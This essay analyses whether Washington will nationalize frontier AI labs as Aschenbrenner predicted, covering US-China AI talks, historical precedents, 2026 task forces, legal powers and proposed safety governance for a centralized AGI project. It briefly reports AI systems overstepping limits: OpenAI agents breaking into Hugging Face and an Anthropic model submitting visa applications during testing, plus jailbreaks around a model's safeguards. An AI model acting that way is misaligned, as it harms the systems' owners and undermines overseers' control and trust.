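The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) covers the speech, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) covers the interview. Bessent called the understanding on military AI decisions one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. But neither government had explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Joe Biden and Xi had reached a similar agreement in November 2024, affirming that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

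These talks show that the two countries can agree on some AI risks before either has won. They do little to refute Aschenbrenner, because none of the commitments limits what either country may build. A country gains almost no military advantage by neglecting a hotline, so neither is much tempted to break out of the agreement. The channel could still help in the kind of crisis that MAIM might cause. If a Chinese data center failed, for example, American officials could quickly deny having attacked it, though their Chinese counterparts might not believe them.

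The Trump administration also seems unwilling to go much further. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", Stan reports. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Three days before they met, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents abroad. Bessent said in the interview that the best defense against dangerous Chinese models was for American labs to keep their lead.

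Washington was thus trying to stay ahead and negotiate at the same time. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union reached agreements without waiting for one side to win. They set up their hotline in 1963 and signed their first treaties limiting long-range missiles and missile defenses in 1972, when the two countries were roughly equal. It took them nine years to get from the hotline to the treaties, whereas the United States and China have only about two years if superintelligence arrives in 2028, as Aschenbrenner now expects.

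## The prediction that Washington will take charge

While the Trump administration negotiated with Beijing over AI in the fall of 2026, private companies still built the technology and decided what to do with it. Aschenbrenner predicts that this will change by 2027 or 2028. In Part IV of Situational Awareness, he describes how he expects officials to come around:

1. AI improves in startling jumps. By 2025 or 2026 it earns big technology companies more than $100 billion a year and beats people with doctorates at raw problem solving. By 2027 or 2028 agents widely automate software engineering.
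2. Something frightens people. AI might help a novice make a biological weapon or hack critical systems on its own. Officials might also discover that Chinese spies have infiltrated the labs, which he thinks is fairly likely to be a major factor in the final trigger.
3. Leading scientists, executives and officials come to agree that superintelligence is close and will decide wars. Around 2026 or 2027 the mood in Washington turns "somber", and people in the Pentagon and Congress start asking whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI.
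4. The government mobilizes "slowly at first, then all at once".

Aschenbrenner admits that this account is extremely abbreviated and that much depends on the warning shots. He also expects the government to act very late. The prediction is therefore hard to check partway through, since he and his critics both expect Washington to have done little by the end of 2026.

The last step is the most doubtful, because officials could believe everything in the third step and still prefer that companies do the work under contract, with some supervision.

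### Covid and the atomic bomb as precedents

Aschenbrenner remembers despairing in late February 2020, when he could see that Covid cases were growing exponentially but the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks, much of the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. He expects AI to follow the same pattern, with officials unable to see where exponential growth is leading until it has almost gotten there.

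The Covid precedent supports "Situational Awareness" on speed and money. The Senate passed the main relief bill, worth about $2 trillion, by 96 votes to 0. But Congress used most of that money to support households and businesses, and it did not take over hospitals or drug companies. The government got vaccines by placing large advance orders with private firms. A similar response to AI would make the labs richer and leave them in charge of the technology.

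The danger of the virus was also much easier to see, because health departments published the number of deaths every day. Almost nobody made money from its spread. AI's worst dangers are still forecasts, and the companies responsible for them are among the most valuable in the country.

His second precedent is the slow start of American atomic research. In 1939 Albert Einstein sent President Roosevelt a letter, drafted by Leo Szilard, warning that a bomb might be possible. Roosevelt set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium, which did very little. Enrico Fermi waited months for a grant of $6,000, about $135,000 in today's money, and Szilard thought the government's slowness delayed the project by at least a year. In 1941 British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible, but the American committee ignored their report for months. The full-scale effort began that December.

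This is a better precedent for the third step, because the government acted on expert agreement, without a demonstration or spy scandal. The British had estimated that about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb, and once senior American scientists accepted that a bomb was practical, Roosevelt approved the work in October 1941. But he was already preparing for war by drafting soldiers and arming Britain, and his advisers feared that Germany had a head start. The decision to begin an all-out effort came on December 6, the day before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

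Roosevelt also did not have to take over an industry from private owners. No company was building atomic bombs for profit, so the government created the industry itself. Private investors, who would not have funded the bomb, are funding AI. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* cites Aschenbrenner's figure that the Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4% of GDP at their peaks, which would be about $100 billion a year today. Investors have committed roughly that much a year to Stargate, the data center venture of OpenAI and its partners. The labs would need government money only if they wanted far more than this and investors refused to provide it.

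Secrecy also made Roosevelt's decision easier. He consulted a handful of people, and the army hid the cost from nearly all of Congress. Aschenbrenner thinks the country should not repeat that secrecy, and he suggests that the Senate confirm The Project's senior officials. That would be more democratic, but it would give The Project's opponents chances to delay or stop it, which opponents of the bomb did not have in 1941.

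Washington eventually mobilized in both of the precedents that "Situational Awareness" cites. The essay doesn't discuss cases in which Washington was warned and never mobilized, such as climate change, which scientists explained to the Senate in 1988. These cases suggest that a serious danger and broad scientific agreement are not always enough to make the government act.

### The commission that asked for a Manhattan Project

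Five months after the essays came out, an official body recommended something very like The Project. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) urges Congress, in the first of its ten key recommendations, to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress would let the executive branch sign broad, multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. The secretary of defense would give AI equipment a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. All 12 commissioners voted for the report, but they voted on the whole document, not this recommendation alone.

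The recommendation was ambitious but short on detail. It defined AGI both as AI that is at least as good as people at everything and as AI that surpasses the sharpest minds at every task, which are different goals. Tong reported in the Reuters story *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the commission stressed partnership between government and business but gave no specific plan for investment.

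Critics complained that the report contained no evidence that China was racing toward AGI. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that the United States should assume China could surprise it at any time and should not wait for intelligence agencies to report that China was ahead. This is an argument for acting without evidence, and it could justify almost any weapons program just as easily. Asked whether people might lose control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged risks but said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese.

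Kuiken also said the program would "have to be contract vehicles with AI companies", and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. So the commission was asking the government to become a very large customer of those companies, though it borrowed the Manhattan Project's name. Aschenbrenner's version could start the same way, but he also expects the labs to merge and their best researchers to move to a guarded site.

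Congress had introduced no specific legislation by that February 2025 interview, and the commission seems to have moved on. Its 2025 report called for a large quantum technology program, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). By November 2026 Kuiken was the commission's vice chair, and its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on China's attempt to control every layer of AI "from wafer to weights". But Radio Free Asia's Chinese-language summary of the 30 recommendations (2026) mentions no AGI project. The commission now wants security reviews before Chinese open-weight models can be used in sensitive settings. It also wants companies that export advanced chips to China to certify that the sales don't take manufacturing capacity from American buyers.

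### The Genesis Mission and the chip trade

In November 2025, Trump signed an executive order for the Genesis Mission, which directs the Department of Energy to use its national laboratories and AI to speed up scientific research. The order compares the effort to the Manhattan Project, but it does not take control of the frontier labs. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* describes the mission as the rhetoric Aschenbrenner predicted without the institutions, since no labs merged, Congress did not appropriate trillions of dollars, and democracies did not form a coalition.

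Chip export policy at first moved in the opposite direction from what Aschenbrenner expected. In May 2025 the administration scrapped the Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan to limit how many advanced chips most countries could buy. That November it approved the sale of 70,000 Nvidia GB300 chips to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and HUMAIN in Saudi Arabia. Aschenbrenner had asked rhetorically in 2024, "Would you do the Manhattan Project in the UAE?" In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to China if the government received 25% of the revenue.

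A government that thought it was months or years from a decisive weapon would be unlikely to sell its rival the parts, even in return for a quarter of the price. The people making trade policy in 2025 probably did not share Aschenbrenner's view of what the chips were for. Some of them also argued that letting China buy American technology would make it dependent on that technology, which makes sense only if the contest is long.

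The Commerce Department's November 2026 limits on chips that China rents abroad bring Washington closer to Aschenbrenner's view. But they do nothing to put the government in charge of American labs, which can train whatever they like on the chips they have.

### Mythos and the spying scandals

The frightening demonstration may already have happened. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability and set up Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that it was less clear how much better it was at finding them.

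Glasswing seems to support Aschenbrenner's premise about command, because a private company chose who would get a tool it considered dangerous. But it is weak evidence for his prediction that Washington will take charge, because Anthropic kept control of the model. In June, the company put another model of the same class on general sale, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the following month, and that did not lead to a government takeover either.

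Aschenbrenner seems to expect a single incident alarming enough to make Washington take charge. So far there have been several moderately serious ones, and each time companies and officials have dealt with the immediate problem and carried on. People may get used to such incidents, in which case the next one will have to be worse to have the same effect.

Washington has also had its spying scandals. In a November 2026 report titled "Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must", the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party accused China of acquiring chip technology through smuggling networks and large-scale fraud, according to *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial...* (2026). Three days after that story appeared, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report that found that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models comes from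 abilities extracted from American ones.

The Homeland Security report compares Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE telephone equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later paid to remove. It therefore recommends an American alternative to cheap Chinese models, better records of which models companies are running, more sharing of threat information, and penalties for illicit extraction. Aschenbrenner predicted that every member of Congress would have a strong opinion once the infiltration came to light. These members do, but they mostly want to keep Chinese products out and make American companies stronger.

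After a spying scandal that month, the government intervened in Nvidia, one of the most important AI companies, and used its influence to restore the previous management. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary, puts the value of Nvidia's restricted chips now in Chinese hands at $10 billion. The head of Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, is alleged to be a Chinese spy. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that the company had broken no trade laws and that he had not believed she was a spy. Nvidia's board dismissed Huang and then reinstated him 11 days later, after what it called "input from senior levels of the United States government". Trump said he had felt strongly that Huang should come back.

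None of this is quite the trigger Aschenbrenner described, because nobody has publicly proved that China stole a frontier model's weights or placed agents inside a lab. He could fairly say that his prediction about Washington's reaction is still untested.

### The Super Intelligence Force

In late September 2026 Trump hosted the heads of AI companies at the White House, where they signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence". Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new...* (2026) reports that the accord would in effect have the industry police itself. On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal work on the technology. Daws (2026) says in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that its job is to put the accord into practice with six frontier developers.

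The membership of the Super Intelligence Force suggests that Washington now treats AI as a matter of national security. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it. Its leaders also include Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and the head of the government's personnel office. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members. The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff.

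The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on October 15. According to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, this started a period of 120 days in which it must work out how the government should handle AI. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on three kinds of risk:

- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure
- biological security and technology with both civilian and military uses
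- "model control and accountability"

The 120 days end around February 12, 2027.

*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael will build an early-warning system for labs to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards) to the government. Clayton and the national cyber director will run a working group on the accord. The leaders told companies that they would not tolerate delayed notification or failure to take responsibility. Their first case concerned an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during testing.

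Participants discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account that Stan cites from Bloomberg. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", which presumably means no court would enforce it. Daws adds that Clayton may let the leading companies set up their own body to write safety and security standards. Clayton would know how such a body works, since he used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees a similar one for stockbrokers.

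The task force might still become powerful. A government that hears about every serious incident will learn much more about what happens inside the labs, and it would need that knowledge to take charge of them. But nobody has yet reported that the task force can approve, stop or direct a training run.

| Measure | What the government does | Control over frontier development |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's 2024 proposal | Would fund AGI through contracts | Some, as the main customer, if Congress adopted it |
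| Genesis Mission | Uses AI for science at national laboratories | None |
| Chip export rules | Decides which foreigners may buy or rent chips | None over American labs |
| Project Glasswing | Nothing; Anthropic chose who could use the model | None |
| White House accord | Collects voluntary promises | Only what companies agree to |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinates agencies and gathers reports of incidents | Information, and perhaps influence |

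### Nationalization from the left

Aschenbrenner expects the national security establishment to make the case for state control. Spencer Ackerman, a journalist and longtime critic of the American security state, has also argued for it. He called for the government to seize the AI companies in an October 2026 column for the news site Zeteo, which he republished on his own site as *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026).

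Ackerman agrees with Aschenbrenner that AI is a weapon of mass destruction and that private owners should not have it, but for different reasons. His concern is popular sovereignty, because he thinks a few "oligarchs" have gained power over everyone else's life, job and freedom. He doesn't trust them to describe their own technology honestly, and thinks they may be building an extinction machine, committing fraud, or both. He also has no faith in the rules they propose for themselves. He says a bill Anthropic drafted would let regulators block a model only if it risked killing more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage.

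He wants to pay the owners nothing. Some readers mistook his column for a call for a bailout, and one told him that France had paid large sums to the owners of the companies it nationalized in the 1980s. He rejected that model. He suggests using the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry.

Ackerman's argument does not depend on superintelligence arriving by 2030 or China being close behind, so a reader could accept it while rejecting Aschenbrenner's military argument entirely. If many voters lost their jobs to AI, that could matter more than the Pentagon's views. Nationalization is therefore somewhat more likely than it would be if it depended on the race with China alone.

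But Ackerman and Aschenbrenner would not want the same project. Ackerman objects to AI companies embedding themselves in the security state, and The Project would put AI at the center of it. He also has few allies so far. He writes that none of the books that inspired his column proposed nationalization, and that he wants to get the American left used to the idea. The column shows that the idea has spread beyond Aschenbrenner's circle, but it is little evidence of whether Congress would vote for it.

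### Two ways to read the record

One argument that Aschenbrenner is on schedule is that he expected the mood in Washington to change around 2026 or 2027, and it has. The technical steps came roughly when he said they would. The best score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, was about 60% when he wrote, and *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had reached 94.3% by May 2026. Then, within seven months, a developer judged its own model too dangerous to release, AI agents carried out a break-in, and a task force was formed under the country's top intelligence official.

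On this reading, the Super Intelligence Force plays the role that the Advisory Committee on Uranium played for the atomic bomb. That committee also dealt with a momentous subject and achieved little in its first meetings. It first met in October 1939, about 26 months before the full-scale bomb project began. If the Super Intelligence Force took as long to lead to The Project, The Project would start in December 2028, just inside the window that "Situational Awareness" predicts.

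The comparison relies on hindsight. Washington sets up many committees, and people remember this one because a bomb project followed. In December 1940, nobody could have told from the committee's work that the government would spend 0.4% of GDP on a bomb.

On the other reading, officials have now heard most of Aschenbrenner's argument and chosen a different course. They talk about superintelligence, worry about China and complain when labs hide incidents, but they also sell chips, sign voluntary accords and leave the companies to compete. This arrangement gives them much of what they want. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* notes that Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department and that Claude became the first AI model authorized for classified networks. The government can use a lab's best model without owning the lab, and it doesn't have to spend public money on data centers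 as long as investors are willing to fund them.

The second reading fits the record better so far. Aschenbrenner was right that Washington would take AI much more seriously, but nearly every time it has had to choose, it has left the companies in charge. This may only mean that officials don't yet believe superintelligence is close, and he never claimed they would act before they believed it. Still, a full merger of the labs by the end of 2028 looks unlikely without a shock much worse than those of 2026. Trump's administration would have to carry it out, since his term runs until January 2029.

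Many things that will probably happen in the next two years won't settle the question. Bigger defense contracts, mandatory reporting of incidents and more task forces would be consistent with either reading. The following events would be much better evidence that Aschenbrenner was right:

- The Super Intelligence Force recommends in early 2027 that labs get government permission before large training runs, and Congress or the president makes it binding.
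- Congress appropriates hundreds of billions of dollars or more for chips and power for a national AGI effort.
- Two or more of the leading labs pool their researchers or their best models in a venture with the government.
- Their core research teams move to a guarded site, where they need security clearances to work.
- An official orders a lab to stop or start training a frontier model, and the lab obeys.

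If none of these has happened by December 31, 2028, Aschenbrenner's dates will have been wrong. Whether he was also wrong about what makes governments act will depend on what else has happened by then. Suppose investigators prove that China has copied the weights of a leading American model, or an AI system shuts down part of the power grid, and Washington responds with fines and another accord. That would be strong evidence against his whole account, because the kind of event he expected to trigger a project would have occurred without leading to one. If nothing of the kind occurs and AI improves more slowly than he expected, he could reasonably say that the trigger had not yet occurred.

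## Legal and organizational forms of a government project

If the US government takes charge of superintelligence, it will have to decide who owns the model weights, who employs the researchers, who chooses what to train and release, and who pays. Aschenbrenner leaves most of these questions open in Situational Awareness, calling the details "a story for another day". The table below gives the most likely arrangement for each of four forms, in order of increasing government control.

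| Form | Owner of the weights | Employer of the researchers | Who decides on training and release | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense contracts | The lab | The lab | The lab, within the law and the contract | Investors and customers, including the government |
| Joint venture of labs and cloud companies | The venture | The venture, or labs that lend it staff | A joint board on which the government has a large say | Investors and the government |
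| Compelled merger | One private company | That company, with government vetting | Government officials | Mostly the government |
| State ownership | The government | A government agency or its contractors | Government officials | Taxpayers, who also compensate the old owners |

### From contracts to ownership

A contract gives the government little control over a lab that disagrees with it. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use", but Anthropic kept its restrictions. On February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System*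 (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026) called the designation "political theater". The government could threaten to stop buying from Anthropic, but it still wanted the company's Mythos model, which the National Security Agency was reportedly using by June to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks (*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, The Cairo Review).

In a joint venture, the labs would contribute models and staff, the cloud companies would contribute chips and data centers, and the government would provide money and protection. Gladstone AI suggests a public-private partnership of this kind in *America's Superintelligence Project*, probably under the Department of Energy, which has experience with supercomputers, security and nuclear nonproliferation. Gladstone doubts the government could pay for everything, since the largest cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure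 in 2025, almost 20% of the federal discretionary budget. It would therefore let investors earn a return on any model the project could sell securely. The government would pay for security, AI control and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund.

In a compelled merger, a lab could not refuse to join or decide to leave. State ownership would also give the government title to the weights, but the government could have control without title. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, can shut down any commercial reactor, though it owns none. Ownership can also come without much control. In June 2026 Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders were both promoting public stakes in the AI labs. A minority stake on its own would give the government a share of the profits and losses but no power over training. Fortune (2026) called such a stake a bailout because the labs were using up tens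 of billions of dollars a year.

Aschenbrenner's preferred version falls between a joint venture and a compelled merger. He cites Boeing and Lockheed Martin as examples, but they compete for orders and keep separate staffs, whereas he expects the labs to merge. He also wants Congress to provide most of the money and the government to make the final decisions. He puts "voluntarily" in quotation marks, which suggests that a lab could not easily refuse. He would leave more to private companies after the initial danger had passed. They could then develop civilian uses, as Boeing did when it built the 707 airliner with technology from its bombers.

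### Soft nationalization

*Soft Nationalization* (Cheng and Katzke, 2024), written for the research group Convergence Analysis, argues that the government will probably never need to take over the industry. Cheng and Katzke expect the government to gain control step by step and to nationalize the labs fully only as a last resort. They list thirteen kinds of tools, including inspections, permanent government liaisons inside labs, licenses for large training runs, security clearances and seats on company boards. They argue that full nationalization would be much harder because companies such as Google and Microsoft are worth over $1 trillion each and have built their long-term plans around AI.

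One reader replied that these obstacles would matter little if officials became truly alarmed about superintelligence. Convergence responded that owning AI is different from controlling it, and that the government mainly wants control over uses that affect national security. This is a good answer if officials worry about hacking tools or weapons designs, but a weaker one if they fear the training run itself, because they would then need to control everything the lab does.

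Cheng and Katzke concede in a footnote that Aschenbrenner allows for contracts and voluntary agreements, so they disagree with him mostly about centralization. He expects one merged effort, while they expect several labs under growing supervision.

Events in 2026 fit their model better so far. A June executive order rejected licensing but created a voluntary 30-day process in which labs give the government access to new models before release. Around the same time, the government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's newly released Fable 5 because officials believed someone had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic said the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. The Cairo Review points out that it was unclear who had the authority to decide this, and that officials, intelligence agencies and cloud companies seem to have improvised. The restriction is the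 clearest case yet of Washington overriding a lab's decision to release a model, although it did not affect training.

### What existing law allows

The Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law, lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic three days before he designated the company a supply chain risk. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes several powers that the government might have had in mind:

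- **Priority.** The government can put its orders ahead of everyone else's. Agencies do this regularly, and the power is well established.
- **Compelled contracts and allocation.** The president can require companies to accept contracts and can control how they distribute goods and services. The wording is very broad, but presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.
- **Forced retraining.** The government might order a lab to remove restrictions from the model itself. This is the most doubtful use, because a retrained model looks like a new product, and a court might treat a lab's training choices as protected speech.

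Hegseth most likely wanted the same model without the contract's restrictions. The government could argue that this is an existing product on new terms, while Anthropic could argue that it doesn't sell such a product. Rozenshtein thinks the allocation wording slightly favors the government, but courts are skeptical when officials claim vast powers under vague laws. He adds that the government may not need to win in court if a threat is enough to make a company give in.

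These powers might also achieve much of what a forced merger would. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that the president might be able to direct so much computing power to a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. The labs would keep their shareholders and their old weights but would have few options besides joining. She warns that using the powers this way would be contested, especially without the support of Congress or the courts.

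Most of the act's powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026. The government evidently still considers the act in force, since the Department of the Interior's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026), a rule issued that December, relies on it. In April 2026 a House committee voted 41 to 0 to advance a bill that would limit the priority and allocation powers to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). This limit might not restrict a president much, since presidents can declare national emergencies on their own authority.

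The president can also act without Congress to keep a lab from leaving the country. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* explains that export controls and emergency economic powers could block a company from moving its money, equipment or model weights abroad. Nationalizing the company would require approval from Congress.

### Seizure and compensation

The main precedent against a president seizing a lab without Congress's approval is a 1952 Supreme Court case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. During the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike, and President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The court ruled 6 to 3 that he had no authority to do so. Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents a general power to seize companies in labor disputes. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a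 separate opinion, which courts still follow, that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action and weakest when Congress has opposed it.

A president today would have a weaker legal basis than Truman had. In 1952 the Defense Production Act still let the government requisition property, but Truman's lawyers told the court that the procedure was too slow. Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Still, Truman held the mills for almost eight weeks before the ruling. A court could order a president to return an AI lab held that long, but officials would already have learned its algorithmic secrets.

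Congress could authorize a seizure, but the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay the owners, normally at market value. The government would probably have to pay for trade secrets as well as buildings, because the Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property. Buying the chip supply would be even harder than buying the labs, since Nvidia alone was worth $3 trillion when Cheng and Katzke wrote. Severe regulation can also count as taking property. *The Nationalization of AI Labs* explains that courts consider the economic damage, the investors' reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. A limit on computing power that destroyed a lab's business might therefore entitle its owners to compensation.

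A crash in AI stocks would make a lab cheaper for the government to buy. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) argue that the government should nationalize OpenAI and Anthropic if investors reject them. But even a cheap lab is worth much less without its staff. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard draws attention to tacit knowledge, the know-how in people's heads, which the government could lose if researchers resigned after it seized the servers.

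### Secrecy and the atomic model

Existing secrecy law leaves a large gap for privately funded research. Under the executive order on classification, officials can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had someone produce it. They can classify research a lab does under a defense contract, but not a discovery it makes with its own money. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government keep a private patent application secret, but labs mostly protect their best methods by never publishing them, rather than patenting them.

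The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 closed this gap for nuclear weapons. Congress gave a civilian commission control of atomic research and made the government the owner of all the country's fissionable material. The act also restricted information about nuclear weapons regardless of who produced it, so a physicist's idea could be secret from the moment he had it. In 1954 Congress let private companies run reactors under license, but for another ten years they had to lease their fuel from the government.

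Under a similar law for AI, the government could own the most dangerous weights and license companies to run them. This would give Aschenbrenner most of the control he wants and still allow private business. However, Congress could define fissionable material by its physical properties, but it would have to define a dangerous model by the computing power used to train it or by its test scores. Algorithms improve so fast that a limit on computing power would soon be too high to cover every dangerous model.

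Defining which ideas are secret would be harder still, because the methods behind a dangerous model also improve harmless ones. Even the atomic rule is vulnerable to a free-speech challenge. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case six months later, after others had published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the rule was constitutional.

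### An AI project compared with the Manhattan Project

| | Manhattan Project | A project to build AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | About $2 billion in total, at wartime prices | Hundreds of billions of dollars a year |
| Workforce | Nearly 129,000 people at its peak | A core of a few hundred researchers, plus builders, operators and guards |
| Starting point | The discovery of fission in 1938 and no industry | Several companies with advanced models and data centers |
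| Private market | None | Large; Anthropic's revenue reached an annual rate of nearly $47 billion in May 2026 |
| Goal | A bomb that explodes | No agreed test for AGI or for alignment |

More than 80% of the Manhattan Project's money went to the sites in Tennessee and Washington State that made uranium and plutonium, and only about 4% to Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb. An AI project's budget would differ in size, but most of it would likewise go to chips, buildings and power. Large budgets do not require state ownership, however. Aschenbrenner points out that Boeing developed the B-29 bomber for the military at a higher cost than the atomic bomb.

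Contractors also ran much of the Manhattan Project. The army owned the plants and made the main decisions, but the chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium works for a fee of one dollar, and the University of California managed Los Alamos. The Department of Energy still runs most of its national laboratories through contractors. *America's Superintelligence Project* suggests that the department could sponsor a consortium of such centers to oversee an AI project. Gladstone also wants Congress to provide money that does not expire at the end of the year, so that budget disputes cannot stop the work.

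The existing market is a bigger problem. The army had no customers to keep, but an AI project would need the same chips to train its models and serve the labs' customers. If it used all of them for training, it would lose revenue that could help buy more.

The most serious difference from the Manhattan Project may be that an AGI project's goal is unclear. When the first atomic bomb exploded in New Mexico in July 1945, everyone could see that it worked. The managers of an AGI project might disagree about whether they had built AGI, and a model that seemed obedient might still be unsafe. The managers would therefore need rules for deciding when to continue.

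### Safety features under time pressure

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes such rules, based partly on interviews with specialists. She takes no position on whether the government should centralize AGI development. She announces four priorities but lists only three: keep assessing whether alignment is possible, keep the option of giving up rapid development, and plan from the beginning for what happens after AGI. She then describes seven safety features:

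1. **Reporting.** Technical teams report to the leadership every quarter, whenever effective compute grows by a set factor, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability. Urgent warnings go straight to the president, and employees can challenge unsafe decisions anonymously.
2. **Pauses.** Any technical employee can stop a training run, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line. A longer pause needs approval from more senior people.
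3. **An expert board.** Congress creates a civilian board with binding authority. A supermajority must approve a model before training, before fine-tuning, before internal use and before it gains access to more systems. Each time, the developers have to present evidence that it is safe to continue.
4. **Audit and risk monitoring.** One team looks for failures in the safety work, and another estimates the chance of catastrophe.
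5. **A geopolitics division.** Its staff track Chinese progress and prepare for crises such as stolen weights or a coup inside the project. They work separately from the developers, who might exaggerate Chinese progress to justify going faster.
6. **A verification project.** A national laboratory develops ways to check whether countries are obeying an AI treaty, including chips that refuse forbidden tasks.
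7. **A plan for automated research.** The board limits how much authority AI systems have and how much they may speed up research.

The geopolitics division and the verification project would probably continue during a race, because other people could do that work without delaying the developers. Emergency warnings should also continue. Hastings-Woodhouse models them on CRITIC, which in its first year cut the time for urgent intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Letting an employee briefly stop work would also cause little delay, though she admits that a saboteur could misuse this power.

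Routine reporting would become harder. OpenAI's safety framework at the time called for new tests each time effective compute doubled. Effective compute usually grows by one order of magnitude a year, so it doubles about every three and a half months. Aschenbrenner expects it to grow by five orders of magnitude a year during an intelligence explosion, which would require new tests about every three weeks. If a proper review took a month, each report would be out of date before the board had read it.

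A deadlock on the board would stop the project, which makes the board look strong on paper but also gives a president in a hurry a reason to weaken it. Hastings-Woodhouse uses the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as one of her models, and in June 2025 Trump dismissed one of its commissioners. She concedes that developers do not yet know how to prove that much more advanced models are safe. Her rules would therefore stop the project until someone learned how, unless the project's leaders decided to accept weaker evidence.

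The limit on automated research is the feature least likely to survive a close race. If AI made research 30 times as fast, she writes, people might need to do 30 times as much checking. A low limit would solve that problem by preventing the intelligence explosion, but Aschenbrenner wants a project in order to win that explosion. A country might accept such a limit if it had a long lead or if its rival had verifiably accepted the same one.

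### Allies and benefit-sharing

The Quebec Agreement of August 1943 is Aschenbrenner's model for his inner circle of allies. Britain contributed scientists and early research to the bomb and gained a veto over its use. In return, Churchill let the American president decide Britain's share of the postwar commercial benefits.

In July 1945, Britain consented to the atomic bombing of Japan. A year later, Congress cut Britain off from American atomic secrets with the Atomic Energy Act. Most members did not know about the Quebec Agreement, because Roosevelt had kept it secret. Britain gave up its veto in 1948, tested its own bomb in 1952 and regained close cooperation only in 1958. An ally joining an AI project would be wise to insist on a public treaty ratified by the Senate.

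Some allies would have more to bargain with than Britain had. The Netherlands has ASML's chipmaking machines, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips need. Britain has many of DeepMind's researchers, but Google owns the company. Allies would give up independent frontier projects and some control over their exports in return for protection, access to the best models and perhaps a say in how the United States used them.

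Aschenbrenner expects the alliance to provide "helpful checks and balances", but he also wants the largest clusters in the United States. An ally's veto would then depend on the United States choosing to honor it, unless the ally could withhold something the project needed. The ally might eventually lose that leverage too, since superintelligence could help the United States replace Dutch chipmaking machines or Korean memory chips.

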